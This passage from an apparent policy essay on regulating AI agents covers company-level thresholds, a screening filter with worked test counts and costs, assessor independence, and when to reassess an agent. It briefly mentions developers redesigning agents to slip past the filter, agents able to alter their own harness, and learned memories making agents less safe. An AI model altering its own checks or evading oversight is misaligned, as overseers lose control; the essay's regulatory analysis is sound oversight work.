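The harness could also undo the adjustment. If a model with low persistence gives up after one failed attempt, a simple loop can prompt it to try again 50 times. The probe's score might stay low while the whole agent became very persistent. Low agency also offers little protection against misuse, since an agent that does what it is told will follow a criminal's instructions too. Measuring agency is a promising research project, but a law could not yet rely on it.

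### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate AI by company rather than by model. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. They give the figure only as an illustration.

Their main argument is that some risks come from how a company operates. It might fail to protect a powerful training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also own two models that are dangerous only together, such as a highly skilled agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has that knowledge. Each might pass its own safety test, but a rule for the whole company could cover what happens when staff connect them.

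Regulating the company also makes it less important to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models and harnesses, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to specify how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in its systems, and also report major decisions between those dates.

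A company might split its research among subsidiaries to stay below the spending limit. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat linked companies as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think this kind of evasion would be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

They give more weight to the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers far behind the frontier, and they admit they have no very good answer. Agents already pose part of this problem, since a small company can connect another developer's model to a hospital's records or a bank's payment system, and that developer may not know what the agent can reach. Regulating large developers could therefore replace compute thresholds for models, but regulators would still need rules for the businesses that deploy agents.

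### A cheap filter followed by tests

Testing every agent would be expensive, so a regulator could use a proxy only to choose which ones to test. Heim and Koessler recommend using training compute this way for models. Suppose 20 of 1,000 agents are dangerous, and a proxy flags 80% of the dangerous agents and 10% of the others. The regulator would test 114 agents and miss four dangerous ones.

| | Dangerous agents | Harmless agents | Total |
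|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to testing | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Cleared by the filter | 4 | 882 | 886 |

With the filter, the regulator tests 114 agents instead of 1,000. Only 14% of those 114 are dangerous, so imposing heavy duties on all of them because of the filter alone would be unfair. If the filter leads only to a test, a developer whose safe agent is flagged loses some time and money.

The four missed agents are never tested, and the test will also make mistakes. If it identified 90% of the dangerous agents it received, it would find about 14 of the 16, and about six of the original 20 would go undetected.

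A stricter filter that caught 95% of the dangerous agents and cleared 70% of the others would miss only one dangerous agent but send 313 agents to testing. The regulator would run 199 extra tests to catch three more dangerous agents. That may be worthwhile if one of them could shut down a power grid, but probably not if the worst outcome is a wrongly booked flight.

Testing a random sample of the cleared agents would help the regulator find out how well the filter works. One sample would probably catch few of the agents the filter missed, since a sample of 50 would have only about a 21% chance of including any of the four. But the results would accumulate over several years, and the regulator could also test any cleared agent that was involved in a serious incident.

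If developers learned to avoid the filter and redesigned five of the 16 dangerous agents to get through, it would miss nine instead of four. A short questionnaire would therefore be better than easily adjusted features such as tool counts and session lengths. It could ask whether the agent can make irreversible changes that nobody reviews, whether it has Willison's dangerous combination of access, and whether it can alter its own harness or parameters. It could also include a list of capabilities like the one in Singapore's framework. The regulator would need to penalize false answers and update the questions whenever they failed to predict an incident.

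### Who pays and who checks

ARC Prize's benchmark runs of GPT-6 Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, depending on the harness and the reasoning effort, which gives a rough idea of what a large test can cost. A safety test could be cheaper or much more expensive, especially if experts have to build a realistic environment. At $25,000 per test, 114 tests would cost $2.85 million, compared with $25 million for testing all 1,000 agents. The stricter filter would cost almost $5 million more, or about $1.7 million for each additional dangerous agent it caught.

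If each developer paid for its own test, the developers of 98 harmless agents would pay most of the bill, and $25,000 could be a serious expense for a small company. Splitting the bill equally among all 1,000 agents would make the fee $2,850 each. A regulator could also charge more for agents that handle money or medical records, since their failures are likely to cost more. Boddy and Joseph would leave some of this to insurers, who could offer lower premiums for safer designs. But insurers need records of past losses to set accurate prices, and they have few for agents.

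Hsu and colleagues distinguish three levels of checking. At the lowest level, a company compiles the profile from its own documents and settings without running tests. At the middle level, the company runs its own tests on the agent, and at the highest, a qualified independent assessor runs the tests. They recommend the cheaper levels for lower-risk agents and independent testing for higher-risk ones.

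A company may use different levels for different parts of the profile, but the overall level is that of the weakest part. If an assessor has verified the agent's permitted actions, setting and controls, but the company has only asserted how autonomous the agent is, the whole profile is at the lowest level. This stops a company from advertising an agent as "independently verified" when nobody has checked whether people supervise it.

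Even an independent assessor depends on the company for some evidence, because only the company has the approval logs. An assessor that wants the company's business next year may also be reluctant to fail its agent. The regulator could avoid this by choosing the assessor and paying it from the shared fee. Hsu and colleagues leave assessors' qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules for later work.

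The number of agents is another difficulty. According to Hsu and colleagues, 20,000 employees of the bank BNY are building agents on its internal platform. No assessor could test every agent thoroughly. Hsu and colleagues propose verifying the platform once, to establish the most that any agent on it can do. Each agent would then need only a basic profile, with more testing for the riskier ones. This would save a great deal of work, but a flaw in the platform's controls would invalidate the profile of every agent that relied on them.

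### When to classify an agent again

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask when an agent has changed so much that it is a different agent. They don't propose an exact rule, but they recommend regular reassessment of each deployment. Hsu and colleagues list changes that would ordinarily end a profile's validity:

- the agent starts work in a new setting
- it gains a more consequential kind of action, such as moving money
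- someone removes a critical control
- the agent gets a new owner
- it can pass work to other agents in new ways
- its model or harness changes in a way that could alter the tested behaviour.

Smaller changes might require only some of the tests, but it isn't yet clear which ones. The answer has a large effect on the cost of testing. If the 114 agents in the example needed a complete test every month, the regulator would have to arrange 1,368 tests a year, compared with 1,000 if it tested every agent once.

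To run fewer full tests, the company could repeat the questionnaire after every listed change and repeat the full test only after replacing the model or getting a more worrying answer. It should do the same for the 886 cleared agents, because an agent that could only read invoices when it went through the filter might gain the ability to pay them a week later.

Agents that learn from their work are harder to deal with because they may change every day without anyone at the company deciding to change them. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, saved lessons made agents less safe, and those lessons would not appear on a list of new tools or models. Hsu and colleagues mention the option of revoking every profile after a fixed number of days unless the company confirms or retests it. For an agent with lasting memory, retesting seems better than confirming, since the company may not know that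 the agent has changed.
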